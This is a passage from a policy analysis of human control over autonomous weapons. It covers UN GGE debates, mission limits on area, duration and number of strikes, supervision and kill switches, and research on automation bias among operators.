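For this reason Boulanin and colleagues treat control of the environment as a separate task. Forces can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships or aircraft. On land, they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings by loudspeaker. They already take such measures around some sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air-defence systems. These measures do not remove the duty to assess the attack, since some civilians will miss the warning or have nowhere else to go. It may be impossible to exclude civilians in a city. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to situations where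 no civilians or civilian objects are present.

### Duration

A time limit is meant to ensure that the commander's information is still roughly correct when the weapon strikes. Designers can set the limit by choosing the size of the battery or fuel tank, and the crew can set a shorter one before launch. Without a time limit, days, weeks or even months might pass between activation and a strike, according to Boulanin and colleagues.

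The right time limit depends on how fast the weapon's surroundings change. Six hours over an empty desert may be safer than six minutes over a road junction. It also matters when people set the limit. At the May 2025 meeting, Human Rights Watch said that the effectiveness of mission parameters depends on how far ahead people set them, and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack. A two-hour limit is therefore more useful if a commander chooses it after looking at the morning's drone footage than if it comes from a manual written a year earlier.

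A time limit also requires the weapon to become harmless when the time runs out. A 1907 Hague convention required certain naval contact mines to become harmless once the user had lost control of them, and the 1996 CCW rules on land mines limit how long some mines can stay active. For a loitering munition, the equivalent is a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Article 36 welcomed such mechanisms in the rolling text but cautioned against seeing them as a solution in themselves. They do not prevent a munition from hitting the wrong target before the time limit expires.

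### Number of engagements

The commander can also limit how many strikes a weapon may carry out before a person has to authorise more. This lets people check the results before continuing and limits the damage from a mistake the weapon would otherwise repeat, although it does not make any single strike more accurate.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a precedent. It bans shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives, but exempts some weapons that avoid the indiscriminate effects of cluster munitions. According to the ICRC, an exempt weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions, and each must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The artillery system described to the GGE in 2018 releases two munitions, well below that limit.

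But the convention counts submunitions per weapon. A battery that fires twenty shells with two submunitions each releases forty over the same field. A limit of one strike per drone still allows fifty strikes if an army launches a swarm of fifty. The commander therefore has to set a limit for the whole operation, and the drones then need to share a running count of their strikes. If the enemy jams the links between them, the safest solution is probably to launch fewer drones.

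### A worked example

The following example uses a hypothetical weapon with invented figures to show the effect of these limits.

A loitering munition searches 100 square kilometres for 2 hours, looking for a type of army truck. At any moment there are 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that resemble the truck, so 20 in the whole area. Traffic replaces them every half hour. The software mistakes each one for an army truck with a probability of 1 per cent, which is about the highest error rate that a flawless trial on 300 vehicles would leave open. The expected number of misidentifications is:

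density × area × (1 + duration ÷ replacement time) × error rate

The 1 in the brackets stands for the vehicles that are already there at activation, and the fraction counts how many times traffic replaces them. Here that gives 0.2 × 100 × (1 + 2 ÷ 0.5) × 0.01. The munition encounters 100 civilian vehicles that resemble the truck and misidentifies 1.0 of them on average. With a smaller area, a shorter search or both, the results are:

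| Area | Duration | Similar civilian vehicles | Expected misidentifications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 40 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |

Cutting the area to a tenth reduces the expected errors to a tenth, but cutting the time to a quarter reduces them only to two fifths, because the vehicles present at activation are at risk however short the search is. In this example, even a search that ended almost immediately would leave 0.2 expected errors over the larger area. A commander who can set only one limit would do better to shrink the area, unless the traffic is very fast.

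The calculation assumes that the munition's camera captures every vehicle, which is pessimistic because one camera cannot cover 100 square kilometres at once. But the formula also allows for only one error per vehicle, although the software could make a mistake each time a vehicle passes under the camera.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may be the more dangerous simplification. If the software made no mistakes in 99 missions out of 100 but misidentified all 100 vehicles in the other because of a low sun, the average would still be 1.0 per mission. The army therefore cannot tell from the expected number whether it faces occasional single errors or a rare disaster involving 100 vehicles.

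A limit on the number of engagements helps most when the weapon's errors occur together, as on the day of the low sun. A weapon that may strike only once can then destroy at most one civilian vehicle, instead of up to 100. The limit helps less when errors are independent. Assuming the weapon meets no real army truck first, a limit of one strike reduces the expected number of civilian vehicles struck from 1.0 to about 0.63 in the large search, and hardly changes it in the smallest one.

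The formula leaves out bystanders near a real target; the number at risk depends on the size of the warhead. It also leaves out civilian objects that the software correctly matches to the target profile. If the profile described the borrowed bus, and five of the 100 vehicles were buses of that model in ordinary service, all five would match. The commander could lower that number by searching a smaller area or for less time, but not by using better software.

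### Which circumstances should set the limits

In May 2025 the Chair asked delegations which contextual factors should determine the amount and timing of human control. Varella reports three detailed answers. Ireland listed the operational environment, the nature of the target, the system's ability to comply reliably with distinction and proportionality, and its predictability. A weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town, and targets that are hard to distinguish from civilians call for more human judgement. France named the system's characteristics, including its transparency, how it learns, its data and the functions it can perform alone. It also named the mission plan and the possibility that environments and targets change over time. Brazil listed the system, the environment and the mission.

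Several of these factors correspond to terms in the worked example. Moving from a town to the open sea lowers the density of civilian objects, a target that is easy to distinguish lowers the error rate, and a changing environment shortens the replacement time. The lists as reported leave out the enemy, though Boulanin and colleagues include the adversarial character of the surroundings, mainly because an enemy can interfere with the commander's controls. An enemy can also change the other factors. Once drivers learn that munitions are searching the open road, they have a reason to park their trucks among civilian ones, which may raise the density of similar vehicles where the munition is most likely to find a real target.

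Human Rights Watch accepted that context may matter, but objected to the argument that autonomous weapons would be safe if armies used them away from populated areas. It said experience shows that once a weapon exists, it is likely to proliferate or be misused. It argued that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". An army that plans to use a weapon on the empty sea may conclude that it needs little human control and build one that allows little. If the war then moves to a harbour, where more control is needed, the army will have only a weapon that doesn't allow it.

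The use of mines supports the objection. The ICRC notes that armies have used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. Designers can reduce the danger by building some limits into the machine, rather than relying on the crew to choose a small search area before each launch. A battery that lasts twenty minutes, for example, restricts a thief or a foreign buyer as much as the original owner, at least until somebody fits a larger one.

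## Supervising and stopping a weapon in operation

A small battery limits how long a munition can search, but it does not protect a bus that pulls up beside the target after launch. A person watching the attack might call it off if the weapon still accepts orders. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US directive on autonomy classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the software is. With a human "in the loop", a person selects the targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects them while a person monitors it and can halt an attack. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

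### Approval, supervision and no intervention

When a person has to approve each attack, the control station shows a proposed target and the weapon waits. The operator may see live video, a symbol on a map or only a label such as "launcher". The time available depends on the target. A radar on a concrete base will still be there in an hour, but a mobile launcher may drive off within minutes. If the radio link fails, the weapon cannot receive approval and has to hold its fire, then circle, fly home or destroy itself. An enemy that can jam the link can therefore protect its forces, which gives armies a reason to want a mode in which the weapon carries on alone. The 2012 version of the US directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting, after losing contact, targets that no authorised operator had chosen.

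The American "in the loop" category includes "fire and forget" munitions, which a person aims at a chosen target but may be unable to recall. A weapon in this category can therefore require human approval before launch even if no one can cancel the attack afterwards.

A supervised weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems can all work this way. Their operators watch radar tracks, each labelled with the computer's classification. They can intervene only after the computer selects a target and before the weapon fires, which may leave them only seconds when a missile is coming in. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI policy group ARI, lists these three systems and the Harpy among weapons that can engage targets without a trigger pull for each shot.

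A crew beside its gun can usually still switch it off when the radio fails. For a munition 50 kilometres away, designers have to decide beforehand what it will do if it loses its signal. If it continues, it operates unsupervised just when the enemy is interfering with it. If it breaks off, the enemy can stop it by jamming as easily as it could stop a weapon that needs human approval to attack.

After launching a Harpy, the crew cannot see the attack or call it off. Jamming communications makes no difference because the crew sends no further orders. This is a large part of the weapon's military appeal.

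The lack of human intervention matters more the longer a munition flies. On 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Brazil contrasted today's fire-and-forget weapons, which operate briefly, with munitions that might search for a chosen target for "hours or even days". It proposed that such a munition fall within the characterisation of LAWS, even if a person had chosen its target, unless personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported the proposal, and Norway called it promising.

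### Deactivation and mission parameters

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS recommends that people be able to switch a LAWS off in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a state could follow this recommendation with a munition that nobody can switch off, as long as a timer destroys or deactivates it.

A timer that makes a munition blow itself up after an hour keeps it from lying in a field for a child to find. A munition that disables its own fuse instead may be safer over a town than one that explodes. But only a stop command can prevent a mistaken attack before the hour is up, and it works only if somebody notices the mistake and the order reaches the weapon.

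Several governments want people to be able to intervene while a weapon is operating. In the online consultation of May 2025, which Varella summarises, France said that operators must be able to monitor a system's reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for direct control, such as deactivating the weapon when necessary and feasible. Mexico wanted people to be able to end an attack if the situation on the ground changes, and to influence the system when they recognise a bias or an unexpected assessment of a target. Russia counted timely intervention and deactivation among the possible forms of control. But Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that IHL does not always require direct control, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target.

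The clause on mission parameters limits a weapon's ability to change its own mission. For example, a commander might send a munition to search one valley for army trucks until noon. If it finds none, its software might calculate that the next valley is more likely to contain them. Under the December text, the system must not be able to make a significant change, such as moving its search to that valley, without human intervention. Human Rights Watch described the corresponding measure in the 2026 draft more strictly, as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

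The difference lies in the word "significantly", which worried some participants in the January 2026 consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will. Shifting a boundary by ten metres to avoid a hill is presumably insignificant, but two hundred such shifts would take the munition two kilometres away. A sensible rule would therefore measure the total change from what the commander authorised.

A system that keeps learning may also start to treat new objects as trucks while every recorded parameter stays the same. On 31 August, INHR, an organisation that convenes experts from countries leading in military AI, told the GGE that a system may remain "nominally under human control" while pursuing its objectives in ways the commander did not intend or authorise. INHR wanted people to be able to slow, pause or modify the system's activity as well as end it.

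The clause also depends on the radio link. A munition that has lost contact cannot receive permission to enter the next valley, so it has to stay in the first one or abort the mission. If the link works, the human intervention may be an officer tapping "yes" on a screen that recommends the change.

### Interfaces and operator training

Whether that tap reflects any judgement depends on what the screen displays and what the officer has learned. The December text recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces", along with written guidance and training in the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomous functions. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures because they help users understand how a weapon functions, which the campaign considers a key component of meaningful human control.

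The text does not specify what an understandable interface must show. A label reading "army truck, 97 per cent" is easy to understand but gives an operator no way to check it. A picture of the vehicle, the features that led to the match and the time left before the strike would be more useful, though they take longer to read. An interface can also show the target clearly but omit the people standing next to it.

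Training goes out of date when a weapon's software changes. Some participants in the January consultation wanted the text to specify that updates to AI systems must lead to new training and technical support. In the September debate on training, the United Kingdom asked for instruction across the whole chain of command, especially for those who operate the weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. Including the whole chain makes sense because the officer who decides how many munitions one operator must watch may never operate the weapon.

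### Whether a stop button amounts to control

Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that the value of a "kill switch" depends on "how much time the operator has to intervene". In a hypothetical case, a munition reports its choice of target 15 seconds before impact. The signals to and from the operator take 2 seconds in all, and the munition cannot pull out of its dive in the last 3, which leaves the operator 10 seconds. If a proper check of the target takes 20 seconds, the operator cannot complete it in time to stop the strike, even if the kill switch works perfectly.

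An operator with only 10 seconds would nearly always have doubts. If operators pressed the button whenever they had doubts, the munition would attack only in the few cases they could clear at a glance. The army would then have something close to an approval system, and would probably tell its operators to be less cautious.

The problem gets worse when one person watches many weapons. If an alert arrives every 5 seconds and each check still takes 20 seconds, the operator can check only one alert in four. The table extends this invented example over an hour, assuming that 2 per cent of alerts concern the wrong target and that a check always finds the error.

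| Time between alerts | Alerts per hour | Checked | Unchecked | Wrong targets among the unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | 180 | 540 | 10.8 |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 180 | 180 | 3.6 |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Under supervision, the weapons attack the targets in all 540 unchecked alerts, and about 11 of those targets are wrong. If each attack needs approval and the operator refuses to approve unchecked alerts, the weapons attack none of them. The army then loses about 529 correct targets an hour, which puts a lot of pressure on the operator to approve without looking.

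Four operators could check every alert, but only if the weapon waits at least 20 seconds before each attack. If it strikes 10 seconds after the alert, even forty operators could not complete a check in time. Real alerts also arrive in bunches, so a queue would form even if they averaged one every 20 seconds. Operators could concentrate on the cases the software marks as doubtful, but they would then miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

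The Interagency Institute, a research organisation, warned the May 2025 consultation more generally that human control can be meaningful only while the tempo of operations stays within human cognitive limits. Beyond those limits, it said, accountability, judgement and legal compliance may fail. On this view, supervision requires a stop button, but whether the button is useful depends largely on the pace the commander sets.

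### How fast armies now choose targets

The recent evidence about tempo comes mostly from decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people but do not carry out the attack. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used one, the Maven Smart System, to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the two teams handled the same number of targets, the human time spent on each fell by 99 per cent. Some of that time had gone to clerical work that people no longer need to do, but some may have gone to checking the targets.

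American forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. A study summarised by UK Defence Journal mentions reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, or one every 48 seconds, and a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list months earlier. In a March 2026 post quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or days into ones that take seconds. These two statements are compatible only if the time is saved in preparation rather than in the decision itself.

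Speed may cause harm even if people check every target properly. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have left many such targets alone, partly for lack of capacity. A traditional process might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day. Armies could therefore cause far more destruction without violating IHL. Shereshevsky calls this a theoretical analysis and says nobody yet knows whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software. One remedy he discusses is to presume a strike illegal if a decision-support system helped to plan it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

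### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Having time to check a target does not help if the operator trusts the machine too much to use that time. The standard military example is the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 after accepting the computer's classification of it as a missile. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the aircraft's identification signal did not register. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

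Two further incidents followed within a fortnight. An American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar lock fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar, and damaged it. On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as an enemy missile. These crews were present and had the legal authority to hold their fire.

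People can also make the opposite error to the one in the Patriot cases and reject a computer's correct output. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the airliner down. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. They call excessive deference to a machine automation bias, and divide it into errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

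### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both over-reliance on AI and aversion to it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the advice was right, and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still being tested. People with very little experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

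Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In easier rounds, where everyone could verify the answer by eye, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. The cadets were less than half as likely to do so, Defense One (2026) reported. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the source of the advice had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

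Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference but do not claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the comparison group got 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing lose little by accepting advice. The cadets also took the survey three years after the comparison group, when AI chatbots had become familiar, and they did so without facing a real incoming missile.

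*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, based on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. The results were the opposite of automation bias. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the machine than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

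The comparison shows which source soldiers trust less, but not how well they check recommendations from either. Soldiers who approve 60 per cent of recommendations from a machine and 70 per cent from colleagues may still be approving bad ones from both. Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and a reader of the blog wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were observing them.

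The field reports from Gaza suggest the opposite but are disputed. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine, according to which the Israeli military used AI to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input and ignored a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of the Lavender system reflected confidence levels accepted by commanders. If so, the main problem was the decision to proceed despite a known error rate, not automation bias.

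The clearest evidence that experts can defer to bad advice comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An operator whose weapon has performed well for months is in a similar position to the radiologists after the first ten suggestions. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy, so operators may supervise a more reliable weapon less attentively.

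### From decision aids to autonomous weapons

SIPRI (2025) advises governments dealing with decision aids to build on what they have learned from autonomous weapons about oversight, compliance and accountability, but warns that the aids also raise distinct issues. Applying results on decision aids to autonomous weapons requires the same caution. The results carry over best to weapons that need approval for each attack, because the operator also accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation. Even so, participants in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first.

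These findings apply less well to supervision, where a person watches a system that is usually right and has to notice when it is wrong. The likely error is failing to intervene, which none of the experiments on soldiers described here measured. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people attach less blame to harmful inaction than to harmful action. This gives an operator who must approve each attack a reason to withhold approval, but it may make a supervisor less likely to intervene, because the attack proceeds if the supervisor does nothing. The Israeli personnel's reluctance to approve strikes therefore doesn't show that they would have pressed a stop button.

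When nobody can intervene after launch, automation bias can no longer affect an operator, but it can still affect the commander who accepts the software's forecast of civilian harm before launch. The commander's decision resembles the ones in the experiments.

### Training, better interfaces and a slower pace

Governments and armed forces that rely on human oversight can reply that automation bias is manageable. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. If the problem is how people work with the machine, armed forces can train those people and redesign their work.

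The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The cadets did better than the civilians, and experience helped the radiologists somewhat, though very experienced ones still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Merely warning people seems to do little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, civilians classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the kind of pattern where the AI's advice was wrong, the error rate was 4 per cent without the advice, 35 per cent with it, and 32 per cent with both the advice and a warning that it could be mistaken. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rate was 24 per cent without the warning and 15 per cent with it.

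An interface can improve or weaken human supervision. Explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to the machine and, according to the study's abstract, more thoughtful about its recommendations. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only when the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make users engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. An interface could, for instance, ask the operator to classify the vehicle from the picture before showing the software's answer, though this would take several more seconds per target.

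Slowing down is the remedy with the simplest rationale, but it has been directly tested the least. In the invented example above, an operator who gets one alert every 20 seconds instead of every 5 can check them all. The Tornado inquiry's finding about delay also supports slowing down. Rest may matter too. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, people relied on automatic cues about as much as they should, even when tired, but fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms.

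Militaries can slow the pace of an attack by launching fewer munitions at a time or by making each one wait for a set period after it reports a target. This is easiest against a parked truck and hardly possible with a naval gun that has seconds to stop a missile. For offensive weapons, the difficulty is mostly that militaries have an incentive not to slow down, since speed is one of the main reasons they buy the software.

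## Is human involvement in development enough?

When a naval gun has seconds to stop a missile, its crew has to make nearly all its decisions before the missile appears, and the gun's designers made theirs years earlier. Governments disagree about how much people can decide in advance, and about how much is left to decide on the day of an attack if engineers have programmed the weapon well and testers have tried it thoroughly.

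### Three claims about timing

Delegates often argue about "early" or "indirect" control without making clear which of these claims they are defending or attacking:

- **Design alone is enough.** Once people have programmed, tested and approved the weapon, nobody needs to assess the particular attack. Somebody still launches it, but that person need not consider the circumstances.
- **Design and planning are enough.** Somebody who knows the circumstances must also assess the operation before activation and limit the weapon's targets, area and duration. Nobody needs to be able to intervene afterwards.
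- **Some control during the attack is always needed.** Between activation and strike, a person must be able to stop the weapon or change what it does.

Many statements resemble one of these claims but do not go as far. For example, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) accepted that people can exercise control during development, including through design and programming, which it called "ethics by design". But in the same passage it insisted on human control at all stages of a weapon's life cycle, so it treated programming as only one part of that control.

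Similarly, a government can deny that human control is always needed during an attack without claiming that planning is always enough. It may think planning is enough for a gun on the open sea but far from enough for a munition over a town. Most governments that have spoken on the subject hold a position like this.

### The exchange of May 2025

At the online consultation of 28 May 2025, the Chair asked whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether earlier, more indirect control can sometimes be enough. The table lists the main answers on timing, taken from Varella's account of the meeting.

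| Speaker | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | People will exercise control mostly at this point | Direct control is not always necessary |
| Australia | Control includes testing during development and setting parameters | Control during selection and engagement is not necessarily required |
| France | Control is essential in development and programming, and in setting the rules of engagement and mission parameters | Operators must be able to monitor reliability, and some situations need more direct control |
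| Russia | Possible means include limits on use and tests in real operational environments | Possible means include intervention and deactivation |
| ICRC | Prohibitions and restrictions help users control the effects | Users must control the effects, but need not have direct physical control at all times |
| Austria | Control is always needed in development | Control is always needed in engagement too |
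| Human Rights Watch | Limits are less effective the further ahead people set them | People should exercise control at the time of the attack |

None of these speakers argued that programming alone was enough. France gave programming the most weight, but combined it with an operational framework for the mission, limited in time, in space and to specific objectives. It added that a system's compliance with IHL depends on the quality of that framework. By that standard, a well-programmed munition would not comply if its search area were badly chosen.

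Germany's "mostly" and Australia's "not necessarily" both allow exceptions, and Australia's wording allows many. Russia named means of control from several stages but made none compulsory, since it wanted each state to choose its own. A defence ministry could in principle use this freedom to decide that testing was enough for a particular weapon, though Russia did not say that it would do so.

The ICRC's answer depends more on whether users can control a weapon's effects than on when they exercise that control. If a munition can search only a few empty hills for ten minutes, its users may control the effects well enough without sending it further orders. Over a city, they might need a working radio link and someone watching.

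### Direct and indirect control

The Chair's question combined two distinctions, between direct and indirect control and between control before and during an attack. Human Rights Watch objected that the question was hard to answer without knowing what "direct" and "indirect" meant. It read the Chair's background paper as implying that a kill switch is direct control and preset parameters are indirect control, but could not tell whether these were the only examples.

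Austria argued that indirect control differs in quality from direct control and does not have to come earlier. For example, soldiers might close a road while a munition is in flight to keep civilian traffic out of its search area. They would limit the munition's effects during the attack without sending it orders. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also counts control of the environment among the main kinds of control in the debate.

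By the final session, several delegations had separated the distinction between direct and indirect control from the distinction between measures taken before and during an attack. Canada said on 1 September 2026 that people could take measures of direct or indirect control before or during an attack, according to the United Nations transcript. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security wanted the text to refer to measures before "and/or" during use, because armed forces are likely to take both.

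Other delegations distrusted the word "indirectly". Sri Lanka called it a "critical legal loophole" that would reduce human control to pre-mission programming or remote oversight. It asked for real-time control but was willing to look for a compromise. Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural".

The worry about "indirect" control is reasonable because the word sets no limit on how remote the control may be. A commander who draws a search area an hour before launch exercises indirect control, and arguably so does an engineer who chose the training images two years earlier. If a text accepts indirect control without saying who must exercise it, a government can read it as accepting control by either person.

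### Whether any government defends design alone

No delegation clearly argues that human involvement in a weapon's design is enough by itself, either in the 2018 United Nations report or in the recorded debates of March 2025, May 2025 and September 2026. The report treated intervention in a weapon's operation as a possible part of human responsibility, "to the extent possible or feasible". In its 2018 paper, the United States called for both better engineering and the exercise of judgement by personnel.

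The group's 2019 report provides a stronger argument against relying on design alone. As the United States reminded delegates on 1 September 2026, the group concluded in that report that humans must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through "a chain of responsible command and control". A software company is not normally part of an army's chain of command. The United States then named three measures it considers always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: using the weapon within such a chain, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. Good programming can help with the last two, but the first requires people with military authority.

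Israel's position comes closest to treating human involvement in design alone as sufficient, although it counts mission planning and activation as well as system design as ways of exercising human judgement. In the same debate, it proposed replacing a draft sentence that might require a human determination for each use. Under its version, control could be direct or indirect, provided that the weapon's use complied with IHL. Because this condition concerns only the result, a state could meet it without showing that anybody had assessed the attack, and might argue that careful programming had made the use lawful. Israel did not make that argument, and its references to planning and activation suggest that it had a commander in mind.

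Several governments hold that planning can be enough. Denmark said that an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement, but not constant direct control. Norway agreed that a determination before activation can be sufficient, but said that it isn't always. Ecuador said that a prior human evaluation cannot be enough by itself, though like Denmark, it did not ask for constant direct control.

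The main supporters of control during every attack are Sri Lanka, Austria and Human Rights Watch, though Austria would accept indirect forms. An older proposal from Estonia and Finland does not necessarily require such control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, report that the two delegations focused on the last interaction between a person and the weapon "before that system delivers force". This interaction comes at different times for different weapons. For a supervised gun it may be a sailor's decision not to press the stop button, and for a Harpy it is the launch.

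Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that most attempts to define the operator's role fail because they apply one formula to every weapon and every use. The result is usually too permissive or too restrictive. Requiring that someone be able to stop every attack would rule out the anti-tank artillery munitions that the GGE heard about in 2018, which nobody can recall in the short time before they strike. Treating planning as always enough would allow a munition to search for targets for days based on intelligence from a single morning.

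### Rules for developers

Governments that want human involvement in development to count as control are not always willing to regulate development. In March 2025 the GGE debated whether its text should refer to the "development and use" of LAWS or only to their use. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea sided with the United States, India and Australia against using the longer phrase throughout. Italy wanted human control across the whole life cycle, including design and the political direction that precedes development. France also accepted the reference to development.

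Some delegations regarded IHL as mainly concerned with use, since a violation occurs when somebody uses a weapon. Pakistan replied that this described only the law of targeting. Weapons law also restricts weapons because of their nature and design, and legal reviews are meant to stop states from developing weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Pakistan asked how a text limited to use would deal with a system whose design made compliance impossible.

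A government can resist rules on development and still count design as human control if it believes that only the outcome of an attack matters legally. But if it accepts no design standard and publishes no tests, outsiders, including other states, cannot judge whether careful design really does control its weapon.

Design can also weaken operators' later control over a system. Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases may enter a system through its programming or training data. If operators do not understand how the system reaches its results, they may be unable to correct the resulting errors before it applies force. Even a government that insists on human control during every attack therefore needs rules for developers.

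### The case for deciding early

An advantage of a programmed rule is that engineers and lawyers can spend weeks deciding what a munition should do if somebody walks up to its target, test their answer in thousands of simulated approaches and correct it. An operator with ten seconds to decide cannot do any of this. Fatigue also does not change how the rule works.

Software may also be able to stop an attack when it is too late for people to do so. On 1 September 2026, Finland told the GGE that every weapon has a point of no return, beyond which nobody can abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort "at any point of the authorized operation". This is slightly overstated, because a munition in the last seconds of its dive may be unable to pull out whatever its software detects. But the software does not have to wait for a radio signal or a human decision,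 so it can usually abort later than an operator can.

These advantages apply only to situations that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect, so they do not apply when headquarters changes the plan.

Existing weapons give a second reason to accept early control. The Phalanx naval gun fires without anyone approving its targets, and gunners have long used artillery munitions that search a small area for tanks by themselves. Both are good precedents for letting a weapon select a target, but not for relying on design alone, because in each case the crew decides to use the weapon at a particular place and time. The sailors know whether a ferry is nearby when they switch the gun to automatic, and the gunners choose an area where they have reason to expect tanks. An abandoned minefield is probably the closest precedent for leaving everything to the mechanism, and few governments would cite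 it as a model.

The most persuasive argument against requiring human control during every attack is that there may not be enough time for it. On 1 September, Singapore gave the example of air defence. Incoming threats may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully while the system operates. A rule requiring such intervention would either ban these defences or reduce the person to pressing a button without thinking.

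The argument is much weaker when the attacker controls the timing. An army that sends a munition to search for trucks for two hours could have chosen a shorter flight or a munition with a radio link. Some targets do leave an attacker little time. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so waiting for a person would let some launchers escape. But IHL already accepts this kind of military disadvantage, for instance when it requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check a target first.

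### What a developer cannot know

In May 2025 Human Rights Watch based its objection to early control on proportionality. The user has to determine, at the time of a specific attack and in an environment that may be changing quickly, whether the civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A developer who finished work a year earlier does not know which village the munition will fly over, who will be in the street or what the commander hopes to achieve.

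Even if a munition can count civilians and follow a rule set during development, that rule also has to reflect what the target is worth that day, as with the radar on the edge of a town. The developer could choose one limit for every target and every war, for example by making the munition break off whenever it detects a person. Such a munition might be quite safe, but an enemy could protect any truck by standing a soldier next to it, and few armies would buy it.

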